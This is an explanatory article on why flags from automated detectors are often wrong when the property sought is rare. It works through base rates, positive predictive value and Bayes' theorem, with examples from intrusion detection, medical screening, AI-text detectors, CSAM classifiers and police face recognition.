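# Combining automated detectors with human review: base rates, sequential testing and positive predictive value

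## What a positive result from a detector means

An automated detector is a test that a computer applies to a large number of cases to find the few that have some property. A case is whatever the detector examines, such as a person, an image, a conversation or a transaction. Police forces use face recognition to look for wanted people in a crowd, AI companies run classifiers over conversations to find abuse of their systems, and welfare offices run statistical models over claims to find fraud. Medical screening works the same way, although the test may be a blood test or an X-ray. The detector scores each case and flags those that score above a threshold. In many organisations, a human then reviews some or all of the flagged cases before anyone acts.

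A reviewer who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how often the detector errs and how rare the property is. If the property is rare enough, most flags fall on cases that lack it, even when the detector seldom errs. People, including physicians and data science students, regularly overlook the rarity, which psychologists call base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy.

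### Counting the flags

Suppose an organisation monitors 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 involve real wrongdoing. Its detector flags 90% of those 100 cases and 1% of the innocent ones. The counts are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 90 of the 100 real cases. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, which is 9,999 cases. A reviewer therefore has 10,089 flagged cases to check. The probability that any particular flag is right is about one in 112, or 0.9%.

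The standard terms are all ratios of numbers in that table. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of monitored cases that are real, which is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. *Sensitivity*, known as recall in machine learning, is the share of real cases that the detector flags, which is 90 out of 100. *Specificity* is the share of innocent cases that the detector leaves unflagged, which is 989,901 out of 999,900, or 99%. The *false positive rate* is one minus the specificity, or 1%. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), known as precision in machine learning, is the share of flagged cases that are real, which is 90 out of 10,089.

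Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single row of the table, so a laboratory can measure them on a test set with any mixture of real and innocent cases, such as half and half. The PPV comes from a column, which combines both rows, so it changes whenever the proportion of real to innocent cases changes. A vendor can therefore quote a product's sensitivity without specifying a population, but not its PPV.

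Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless for rare properties. The detector in the example gets 989,991 cases right (99.0%), fewer than the 999,900 (99.99%) that a program would get right by never flagging anything.

A flag is strong evidence that a case is real, even though most flagged cases are not. Before the detector runs, a randomly chosen case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. A flag raises that chance to 1 in 112, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 99,000.

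### Bayes' theorem in two forms

Bayes' theorem is the general rule for getting from "how often do real cases produce a flag" to "how often do flags come from real cases". For a detector it reads:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both real and flagged. The denominator is the share of all cases that the detector flags, real and innocent together. With the numbers of the example:

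$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.90}{0.0001 \times 0.90 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.00009}{0.010089} \approx 0.0089$$

Multiplying top and bottom by a million gives back 90 over 10,089, so the formula is the same count in different units.

The other form uses odds. The odds that something is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Write Bayes' theorem once for "real, given a flag" and once for "innocent, given a flag", and divide one by the other. Both have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves:

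$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The *prior odds* are the odds that a case is real before the test result is known, and the *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times as often that result occurs among real cases as among innocent ones. For a flag, it is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 9,999, about 1 to 111, which is again a probability of 0.9%.

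The odds form separates the detector's contribution from what the organisation knew beforehand. If two tests err independently, a second positive result multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, which raises the PPV. The odds form also shows why the same detector can work very well in one setting and very badly in another. In the next table, which again assumes 1,000,000 cases, the likelihood ratio is 90 in every row and only the base rate changes.

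| Base rate | Real cases flagged | Innocent cases flagged | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The number of innocent cases flagged barely changes between rows, because nearly all cases are innocent in every row. The number of real cases flagged falls tenfold from each row to the next. Someone has to estimate which row an organisation is in, often from poor data, and an error of one row greatly changes the probability that a flagged case is real.

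The rows also apply to individual cases about which something is already known. Suppose users can report accounts, and one in ten reported accounts is a real case. The prior probability for a reported account is then 10%, and a flag on it is right about nine times in ten, while a flag on a randomly chosen account is right less than once in a hundred. This assumes that the detector errs as often among reported accounts as among the rest, which someone would have to check.

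### Why the false positive rate matters more than sensitivity

Doubling a detector's sensitivity would raise the likelihood ratio exactly as much as halving its false positive rate, but the false positive rate has more room to improve. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. If the detector in the example caught every real case, its likelihood ratio would rise from 90 to 100 and its PPV from 0.89% to 0.99%, a change a reviewer would hardly notice. With sensitivity unchanged, lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% would give a PPV of 8%, lowering it to 0.01% would give 47%, and lowering it to 0.001% would give 90%.

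It can therefore be worth giving up some sensitivity to get fewer false positives. Raising a detector's threshold reduces both true and false positives. If a higher threshold halved the sensitivity but cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the PPV would rise from 0.9% to 31%. The detector would then miss 55 of the 100 real cases instead of 10. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed case is, which the PPV does not take into account.

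A quick first check is to compare the detector's false positive rate with the base rate times the sensitivity. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if true flags outnumber false ones, and for a rare property this requires a false positive rate below roughly that product. In the example, the limit is 0.009%, or one false flag for every 11,000 innocent cases. The detector's actual rate of 1% is about 110 times too high.

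### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to programs that read a network's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, which might produce 1,000,000 log entries (audit records) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated, from an earlier study of the traces intrusions leave in system logs, that each would affect ten records. Twenty records in a million is a base rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 0.002%, one-fifth of the rate in the running example.

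Axelsson also assumed that a single security officer, probably with other duties, answers the alarms. He knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, and turned to research on people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. On his reading, most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false, so a PPV of 50% is a lenient requirement.

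Axelsson then worked out what the detector would have to achieve. With perfect sensitivity and a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, one in 100,000, the PPV is 66%. Lowering the sensitivity to 70%, which he thought more realistic, reduces the PPV only to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 10⁻³, however, the PPV falls to about 2% even with perfect sensitivity. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a rate of 10⁻³ means about 100 false alarms a day against two real ones. One person could conceivably check that many, but Axelsson worried that the officer would learn to ignore all alarms if the PPV was low.

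He therefore required a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 per event, and he compared this with other researchers' published test results. In the tests he plotted, anomaly detectors, which learn normal behaviour and raise an alarm at departures from it, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Across the weaker systems, the rates were ten to a thousand times too high, so he estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct. A few systems came close to the target, including the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That evaluation used simulated traffic, and Axelsson could not examine its data because of US export restrictions, so he left open whether the good results would hold on a real network.

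The weak point of the argument is the base rate, as Axelsson acknowledged. He guessed two intrusions a day because figures for real attacks were hard to find. If intrusions were ten times as common, a detector with ten times the false positive rate would have almost the same PPV. The guess would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for the problem to disappear, and Axelsson remarked that a site where intrusions made up 30% of activity would have more serious problems than its alarm system. The detectors he compared are now more than 25 years old and are no guide to current products, but the calculation still applies.

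He calls the PPV the "Bayesian detection rate" and uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. In the formulas it is the share of innocent events that raise an alarm, while in the passages on the officer's patience it is the share of alarms that are false. In the running example the first is 1% and the second is 99%, so anyone who reads that a detector has a "1% false alarm rate" needs to know which one the writer means.

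### How people read a positive result

Experimenters have documented roughly this confusion since the 1970s. In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 people at four Harvard Medical School teaching hospitals (20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians) about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. The participants had to give the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. Out of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the participants answered correctly. The question leaves out the test's sensitivity, so the solver has to assume that the test catches every ill person. This omission cannot explain the wrong answers, because a lower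 sensitivity would make the correct answer even lower.

Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan, who recount this experiment in Communications of the ACM, gave a machine-learning version of it to 98 students taking courses in data science or machine learning. In their question, an algorithm recognises every photo of a lion, wrongly labels 5% of photos of other animals as lions, and runs on a collection in which one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. The students had to pick the probability that a photo labelled "lion" really shows one. Of the students, 39% chose the right answer, about 2%, and 32% chose 95%. That figure is the algorithm's specificity, the share of non-lion photos it does not label as lions. The students may have done better than the physicians partly because the multiple-choice format allowed lucky guesses, but more than half of those who answered correctly explained their choice with Bayes'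 theorem.

Another standard problem, about mammography, goes back to work by David Eddy in 1982. In the wording that psychologists later adopted, 1% of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it, so a woman with a positive mammogram has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. *On the Significance of Information* (Jacobs, 2021) reports that when Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave participants problems of this kind in 1995, only 16% of the answers were right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave credit only for exact answers that the participant's written working supported.

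Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that percentages made the problems hard, so they rewrote the problems as counts. In one, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. So of the 103 women with a positive mammogram, 8 have cancer. With this wording, the share of correct answers rose to 46%.

Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*. The counts have to come from splitting one population into parts, so that "8 of 10" already reflects the base rate of 10 ill women in 1,000. "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 women without it test positive" also uses whole numbers, but it omits the base rate, and the reader must multiply it back in. The first table in the running example uses natural frequencies, whereas a vendor's statement that a product "flags 900 in 1,000 real cases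 and 10 in 1,000 innocent ones" omits the base rate.

McDowell and Jacobs pooled this research in a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 papers, with 9,611 participants and 226 separate estimates of how many people solve such problems. For a study with no special features, their model estimates that 4% of people answer correctly with conditional probabilities (95% confidence interval 1% to 14%) and 24% with natural frequencies (13% to 40%). Natural frequencies therefore improve the odds of a correct answer sevenfold, but about three people in four still get it wrong. The lack of special features is one reason why these estimates are lower than Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 16% and 46%. Results from single experiments with natural frequencies ranged from 2% to 90%, and the features that McDowell and Jacobs coded left most of that spread unexplained.

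They also coded factors that are useful to anyone designing a screen for reviewers. Adding a visual aid, such as a tree diagram or a two-by-two table, raised the share of correct answers by 23 percentage points with natural frequencies and 22 with probabilities, the largest effect of any change to the problem itself. With natural frequencies, participants with high numeracy scored 25 points higher than those with low numeracy. Education and profession mattered less. Samples of university students, physicians or executives scored only 7 points higher than samples of the general public, pupils or older adults, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, for example, gives results for four such tasks, on which 87 of 442 responses (20%) were correct with percentages and 170 of 438 (39%) with natural frequencies.

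Many people fail even with the easy version. To find out why, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, had participants write down their calculations. In one of their illustrations, which has the same base rate as the running example, 10 of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle marks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 who are not addicted. The proportion of people with needle marks who are addicted is therefore 10 out of 200, or 5%, which takes one addition and one division to work out. Many participants converted counts of this kind back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues attribute this to habit, since German schools teach probability almost entirely through percentages and fractions, and pupils may come to think that counting is not proper mathematics.

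Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some, including Gigerenzer, think human minds handle counts best because they adapted to learning from events one at a time. Others support the "nested sets" account, in which counts help only because they make it obvious which group is part of which, and any equally clear format would work as well. A direct test is to keep a problem's structure but change its wording from 8 women in 1,000 to "8 chances in 1,000" for one woman. Across seven such comparisons, the meta-analysis estimates 40% correct answers with natural frequencies and 19% with chances. This somewhat favours the first explanation, although the intervals are very wide. The dispute hardly matters for presenting a detector's results, because the same table of counts is a good choice under both explanations.

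The newest review, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), gives 20% to 50% as the typical range of correct answers with frequency formats. Fenwick and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on formats and too little on how people acquire the skill. Training improves performance with both counts and probabilities. They say mathematically trained people can be highly accurate even with bare probabilities, but the evidence they cite is their own manuscript, still in preparation. If they are right, an organisation could train its reviewers to calculate the PPV. It could also calculate the PPV for them and show it next to the flag. The experiments offer little guidance on that option, because nearly all of them test whether people can work out the number, not what they do once they have it.

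## Estimating the base rate and the false positive rate

The running example used assumed base and error rates, but a real organisation has to estimate them, preferably before anyone acts on a flag. The sensitivity of a usable detector is between perhaps 50% and 100%, so a bad estimate of it changes the PPV by at most a factor of about two. But estimates of the base rate and the false positive rate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

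### Why a random sample seldom settles the base rate

A direct way to measure a base rate is to draw cases at random, have people establish whether each one is real, and count those that are. This works well for a common property. If 10% of cases are real, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 8% to 12%.

In the running example, where one case in 10,000 is real, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no real cases. If the organisation finds none, it can conclude only that the base rate is probably below 0.3% (a figure explained later), a limit thirty times the true rate. The example's detector would have a PPV of 21% at a base rate of 0.3%, but its PPV at the true rate is 0.9%. After labelling 1,000 cases, the organisation therefore still cannot tell whether a fifth of its flags are correct or fewer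 than one in a hundred.

Larger samples improve the base rate estimate slowly, because its precision depends almost entirely on the number of real cases in the sample. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten real cases, and with a count of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 real cases, which in the example means labelling the whole million.

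Labellers also have a false positive rate, and when real cases are rare, it distorts their labels just as the detector's false positive rate distorts its flags. Suppose the labellers are very good and wrongly call only one innocent case in 1,000 real. In the sample of 100,000, they would record about 100 false cases alongside the ten real ones, so the estimated base rate would be about eleven times the true rate.

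For lack of better data, many organisations estimate the base rate from their records of bans, convictions or complaints. These records count only the cases somebody noticed, so they give a lower limit. That limit can still be useful, because calculating the PPV from both the lowest and the highest defensible base rates reflects the uncertainty better than calculating it from a single guess.

### Working back from the flag rate

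Labels are expensive and flags are cheap, so it is tempting to infer the base rate from how often the detector flags a case. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard way of doing this in 1978, for medical screening. The flag rate is the denominator of the PPV formula, written here with the specificity:

$$\text{flag rate} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

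Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false positive rate, which is how far the flag rate exceeds what it would be if every case were innocent. Dividing by the denominator scales this excess up to allow for the real cases that the detector missed.

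In the running example, the detector flags 10,089 of 1,000,000 cases, a flag rate of 1.0089%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the correction gives 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001, the true base rate. This works only because the specificity figure is exactly right. If the organisation's figure for specificity is slightly wrong, the estimate changes as follows.

| Specificity assumed | Estimated base rate | Estimated real cases in 1,000,000 |
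| --- | --- | --- |
| 98.9% | −0.10% | −1,025 |
| 99.0% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 99.01% | 0.02% | 212 |
| 99.1% | 0.12% | 1,222 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimate. An error of a tenth of a point either multiplies it by twelve or makes it negative, which at least clearly shows that something is wrong. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% when the truth is 90% changes the estimate from 100 real cases to 113. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so even a small error in either one can be large relative to their difference.

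In April 2020 Eran Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the new coronavirus, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. The test had previously given two positives among 401 blood samples known to lack the antibodies, a false positive rate of 0.5%. But two in 401 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.8%, which would produce about 60 positives among 3,330 uninfected people, more than the survey found. The statistician Andrew Gelman and others objected that the data could not rule out a prevalence close to zero. For a revised version of the paper, the researchers gathered results on about 3,300 negative samples and again estimated the false positive rate at 0.5%, with much less uncertainty.

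So the correction is useful when the base rate is large compared with the uncertainty in the false positive rate. For anything as rare as the running example, an organisation would need to know its false positive rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, and it would have to label an enormous number of cases first.

### Which population the base rate describes

The base rate and the false positive rate should use the same unit, such as accounts or messages. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts that send 100 messages each, and that 100 of these accounts are abusive, with five abusive messages from each. One account in 10,000 is abusive, but only one message in 200,000. If the developer measured the detector's false positive rate per message, the base rate should also be per message. Using the rate per account would overstate the prior odds twentyfold.

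Choosing the population is harder because every case belongs to many groups at once. An account may be new, registered in a particular country and the subject of a complaint, and each of those groups has its own base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. Narrower groups describe the individual case better but contain fewer cases from which to estimate the rates. A workable approach is to use the narrowest group for which the organisation has decent figures on both the base rate and the detector's errors.

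Base rates can differ widely between groups and change quickly, as university applications show. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) applied commercial AI-text detectors to 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each application included five essays, and the programme prohibited generative AI from 2023. The main detector, GPTZero, flagged at least one essay from 21.8% of applicants in 2023 and from 56.1% in 2025. The 2025 figure was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. Even a careful estimate of the base rate from 2023 would have been badly out of date two years later. Whether an admissions office should use an applicant's nationality as evidence at all is a question of law and fairness.

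### Testing on cases known to be innocent

To measure a false positive rate, one runs the detector on cases known to be innocent and counts the flags. Innocent cases are plentiful when the property is rare, and if it is rare enough, an unlabelled random sample gives a rough answer. In the running example, the flag rate on all cases is 1.0089% and the false positive rate is 1%, so treating every monitored case as innocent overstates the false positive rate by less than one part in a hundred. That is accurate enough to plan the reviewers' workload, but not for the Rogan–Gladen correction, which depends entirely on the small difference between the two rates.

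A good detector may flag none of the innocent cases in a test, and its developer may then be tempted to claim a false positive rate of zero. The *rule of three* gives the limit of what such a test can show. If the true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flags in $n$ independent innocent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

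$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no errors in $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. With one error the bound is about $4.7/n$, and with two it is about $6.3/n$.

A detector that flags none of 1,000 innocent cases could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. At the running example's base rate and sensitivity, that rate gives a PPV of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01%, where the PPV reaches 47%, takes 30,000 innocent cases with no flags. Showing that it meets Axelsson's requirement of one in 100,000 for intrusion detection would take 300,000. The cases also have to be independent. If the detector tends to wrongly flag particular people's writing styles, 30,000 messages from 50 people are closer to 50 independent cases than to 30,000.

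The remaining difficulty is finding cases known to be innocent, and Isley and colleagues had an unusually good way to do this. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one day before that year's application deadline, so they assumed that no essay submitted from 2020 to 2022 was written with such a tool. Under that assumption, any flag on those essays is a false positive. They tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, at several settings. Both can label a text as AI-written, human or mixed, and GPTZero also gives a confidence level.

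| Detector and label counted as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged (2020, 2021, 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero, AI-written, high confidence | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 1.4% |
| GPTZero, AI-written, any confidence | 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.4% | 1.7%, 1.3%, 1.8% |
| GPTZero, AI-written or mixed, high confidence | 0.8%, 0.6%, 1.0% | 4.0%, 2.9%, 4.3% |
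| GPTZero, AI-written or mixed, any confidence | 1.4%, 1.0%, 1.6% | 6.4%, 4.7%, 6.8% |
| Pangram, AI-written | 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5% |
| Pangram, AI-written or mixed | 1.4%, 1.6%, 2.8% | 6.3%, 7.2%, 11.9% |

The rates per applicant are several times higher because an applicant with five essays has five chances of a false flag. If the detector errs on 1.4% of essays, independently, it will wrongly flag at least one essay from 6.8% of honest applicants. The observed figure for GPTZero's loosest setting in 2020 was 6.4%. Companies that test their detectors on documents tend to quote a rate per document, but a university that might reject or discipline a person needs the rate per person. Isley and colleagues chose their settings by the rate per applicant and kept only the two that averaged below 1%: GPTZero's AI-written label with high confidence (0.8%) and Pangram's AI-written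 label (0.3%).

Earlier research had found that AI-text detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. Isley and colleagues looked for higher false positive rates among international applicants and among those who had taken an English test, and found no evidence of them. The result applies to two recent detectors and one pool of applicants to a selective programme, so it would be rash to extend it to schoolchildren learning English.

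With a false positive rate in hand, there is a quick way to bound the PPV without knowing the base rate or the sensitivity. False flags cannot make up a larger share of all cases than the false positive rate, so

$$\text{PPV} \geq 1 - \frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{flag rate}}$$

In 2025 GPTZero flagged 56.1% of applicants. If it flags 0.8% of honest ones, at most 0.8 of those 56.1 percentage points are mistakes, and at least 98.6% of the flagged applicants had submitted an AI-written essay. In 2020 the same detector with the same settings had a PPV of zero, because every applicant it flagged was innocent. Nothing about the detector had changed in between. (The bound holds for the running example as well, where it comes to 0.9%.)

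The calculation assumes that the false positive rate from before ChatGPT still applies to honest essays in 2025. The rate may have risen since, for instance if people who read a lot of AI prose have started to write like it. No later batch of essays is certain to be human-written, so the current rate can't be measured in the same way. But even a fivefold increase, to 4%, would leave the PPV at 93% or more.

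The Rogan–Gladen correction works well on these numbers too. The detector flags more than half of applicants, so a false positive rate of 1.4% instead of 0.3% changes the estimate by only about half a percentage point. Sensitivity is now the unknown that matters. The estimated share of 2025 applicants who submitted an AI-written essay is 56% if sensitivity is perfect and 70% if it is 80%. Isley and colleagues had no essays known to be AI-written with which to measure sensitivity, and they think their estimate of this share is probably too low.

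### Why published accuracy does not transfer

Few organisations have a set of cases in their own files that they know are innocent, so most rely on error rates published by the developer or an outside tester. PPV is the worst published figure to reuse, because developers often test on equal numbers of real and innocent cases. The running example's detector has a PPV of 98.9% on such a test set but only 0.9% on the monitored population.

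Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the cases in the test sample, so they can vary with the mix of cases, although they do not depend on the base rate and textbooks sometimes treat them as fixed. Suppose a detector of abusive images wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary pictures but 20% of innocent family photographs of small children. A test on general stock photography would report a false positive rate of about 0.1%. On a photo-sharing service where one picture in twenty is such a family photograph, the same detector would have a false positive rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, eleven times the published figure.

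Data preparation can matter just as much. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed formatting marks, page headers and the text of the essay questions. This cleaning changed the detector's label for 1,015 essays, 2.7% of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. Some of the 865 may have been AI-written, but they make up more than 2% of all essays, while the false positive rate after cleaning was 0.1% to 0.3%. An admissions office that pasted in raw documents therefore could not count on the published rate.

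Until recently, buyers of detectors for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had no published error rates to use. Platforms find known images by matching them against digital fingerprints of material that investigators have verified, but they need a classifier to find new ones. In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) counted fewer than five such classifiers on the market, none with standard documentation of its errors. Some developers train on verified abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which will miss abuse images without explicit nudity or a visible face. Buyers typically could not find out which method a product used. As a result, teams set thresholds badly and assigned reviewers poorly, and some stopped using the tools.

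OpenAI (2026) published a model card in November describing the intended use, performance and limits of a CSAM image classifier that it offers free to vetted organisations. The card covers offline evaluation, on a fixed set of images, separately from online evaluation, on images from actual use, and the online part includes a section on how to interpret precision. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated from user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* gives the same figure as a reduction in the images that need review. Both articles report that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to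 contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

That last figure follows from the other two. If the same number of abusive images sits among 52% as many flags, the PPV rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.9. This factor compares two tools and doesn't establish the PPV of either, which could have risen from about 1% to 2% or from about 40% to 80%. Had the running example's detector improved by the same amount, its 10,089 flags would fall to 5,246 and its PPV would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. Removing those false flags would nearly halve the reviewers' work, but about 98% of the remaining flags would still be false.

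The press also reports an absolute figure, with reviewers confirming 72% of flags as previously unidentified CSAM. El Observador, a Uruguayan newspaper, says this comes from tests on production images that humans reviewed. Newsroom America attributes it to reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image-generating models and tried the classifier early, and says it covers only high-confidence flags. The narrower description is safer to use, because the PPV across all flags would normally be lower than the PPV among the most confident ones. Two other early users reported figures that are not comparable with this one. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a measure of sensitivity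 rather than PPV.

How much would the 72% tell another platform? The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives a way to carry a PPV from one population to another, provided that the likelihood ratio stays the same:

$$\text{new posterior odds} = \text{old posterior odds} \times \frac{\text{new prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

A PPV of 72% means the odds that a flagged image is abusive are 72 to 28, or about 2.6 to 1. On a platform where abusive images are ten times rarer, the odds fall to 0.26 to 1 and the PPV to 20%. If they are a hundred times rarer, the PPV is about 2.5%. A company that hosts image generators and one that stores family photographs could easily differ by that much, so the second should not plan its review around the first one's 72%.

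The proviso about the likelihood ratio is doubtful too, because the classifier's sensitivity varies with the race of the child shown. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported in the model card. The classifier's sensitivity would therefore differ between a platform whose users come mostly from West Africa and one whose users come mostly from Scandinavia. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on past cases from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers built on other collections, such as the British police database, to perform differently. They also think it reasonable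 to expect similar gaps in competing products, whose developers publish nothing that would let anyone check.

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running the detector on its own cases for a while without acting on the flags, and reviewing a random sample of the flagged cases. This measures the PPV directly, on the population the detector will be used on. To estimate how many real cases the detector misses, reviewers also have to sample the unflagged cases.

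### What to divide the false alerts by

Live face recognition scans the faces of people who walk past a camera, compares each with a watchlist of wanted people, and alerts officers when the similarity exceeds a threshold. (Searching a database for a face from a crime scene, which has led to wrongful arrests, is a different use with different odds.) Police forces that use it report false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned, which is practically the false positive rate when the watchlist is short and the crowd is large. Their critics prefer to divide false alerts by the total number of alerts, which gives one minus the PPV. Each side considers the other's figure misleading. These are the same two quantities as Axelsson's two senses of "false alarm rate".

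South Wales Police used facial recognition in Cardiff around the Champions League final in June 2017. By the force's figures, the system raised 2,470 alerts, of which 173 were correct and 2,297 (93%) were false. About 170,000 people came to the city for the final. As an illustration, if the cameras had scanned each of them exactly once, the false alerts would have come to 1.4% of faces scanned.

When the figures became public in 2018, South Wales Police replied that no face recognition system is completely accurate, that many of the watchlist images supplied by UEFA, Interpol and others were of poor quality, and that accuracy had improved since. It also said no false match had led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch nevertheless based a campaign on the share of alerts that were wrong, which it put at 91% for South Wales Police and 98% for London's Metropolitan Police.

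The dispute over which denominator to use became explicit in 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex had observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trials, in which the system produced 42 matches, and they could confirm only eight as correct. The press reported this as an error rate of 81%. The Met preferred to divide by all the faces the system had processed, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be right. The share of matches confirmed as correct also depends on the denominator. It is 19% of all 42 matches, but 36% of the 22 in which officers stopped and identified the person. The 19% figure in effect counts the matches that nobody followed up as errors, while the 36% figure leaves them out.

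The rate per face is the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert, so it is the relevant rate for someone deciding whether to walk down a street with cameras. An officer who has just received an alert, and the person the officer is about to stop, need to know the share of alerts that are wrong. Even a very small rate per face doesn't determine that share, because it also depends on how many wanted people walked past.

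The Met's more recent figures are far better by either measure. In the twelve months to September 2025, it scanned about 3.1 million faces and received 2,077 alerts, ten of which it counted as false. That is 0.0003% of faces, or one in 315,000, and 0.5% of alerts. The PPV of 99.5% is remarkably high given that, judging by the correct alerts, only about one face in 1,500 belonged to someone on the watchlist. But it also depends on where the Met put its cameras and whom it put on the list. If people on the watchlist had been a hundred times rarer in those crowds, there would have been about 21 correct alerts and the same ten false ones, so about a third of all alerts would have been wrong.

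A longer watchlist also gives an innocent passer-by more chances to resemble someone on it, because the system compares each face with every entry. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's system for a 2023 report, it found about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a list of 10,000 people and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000, at the same threshold. Even a rate per face therefore means little unless the force also gives the threshold and the size of the list.

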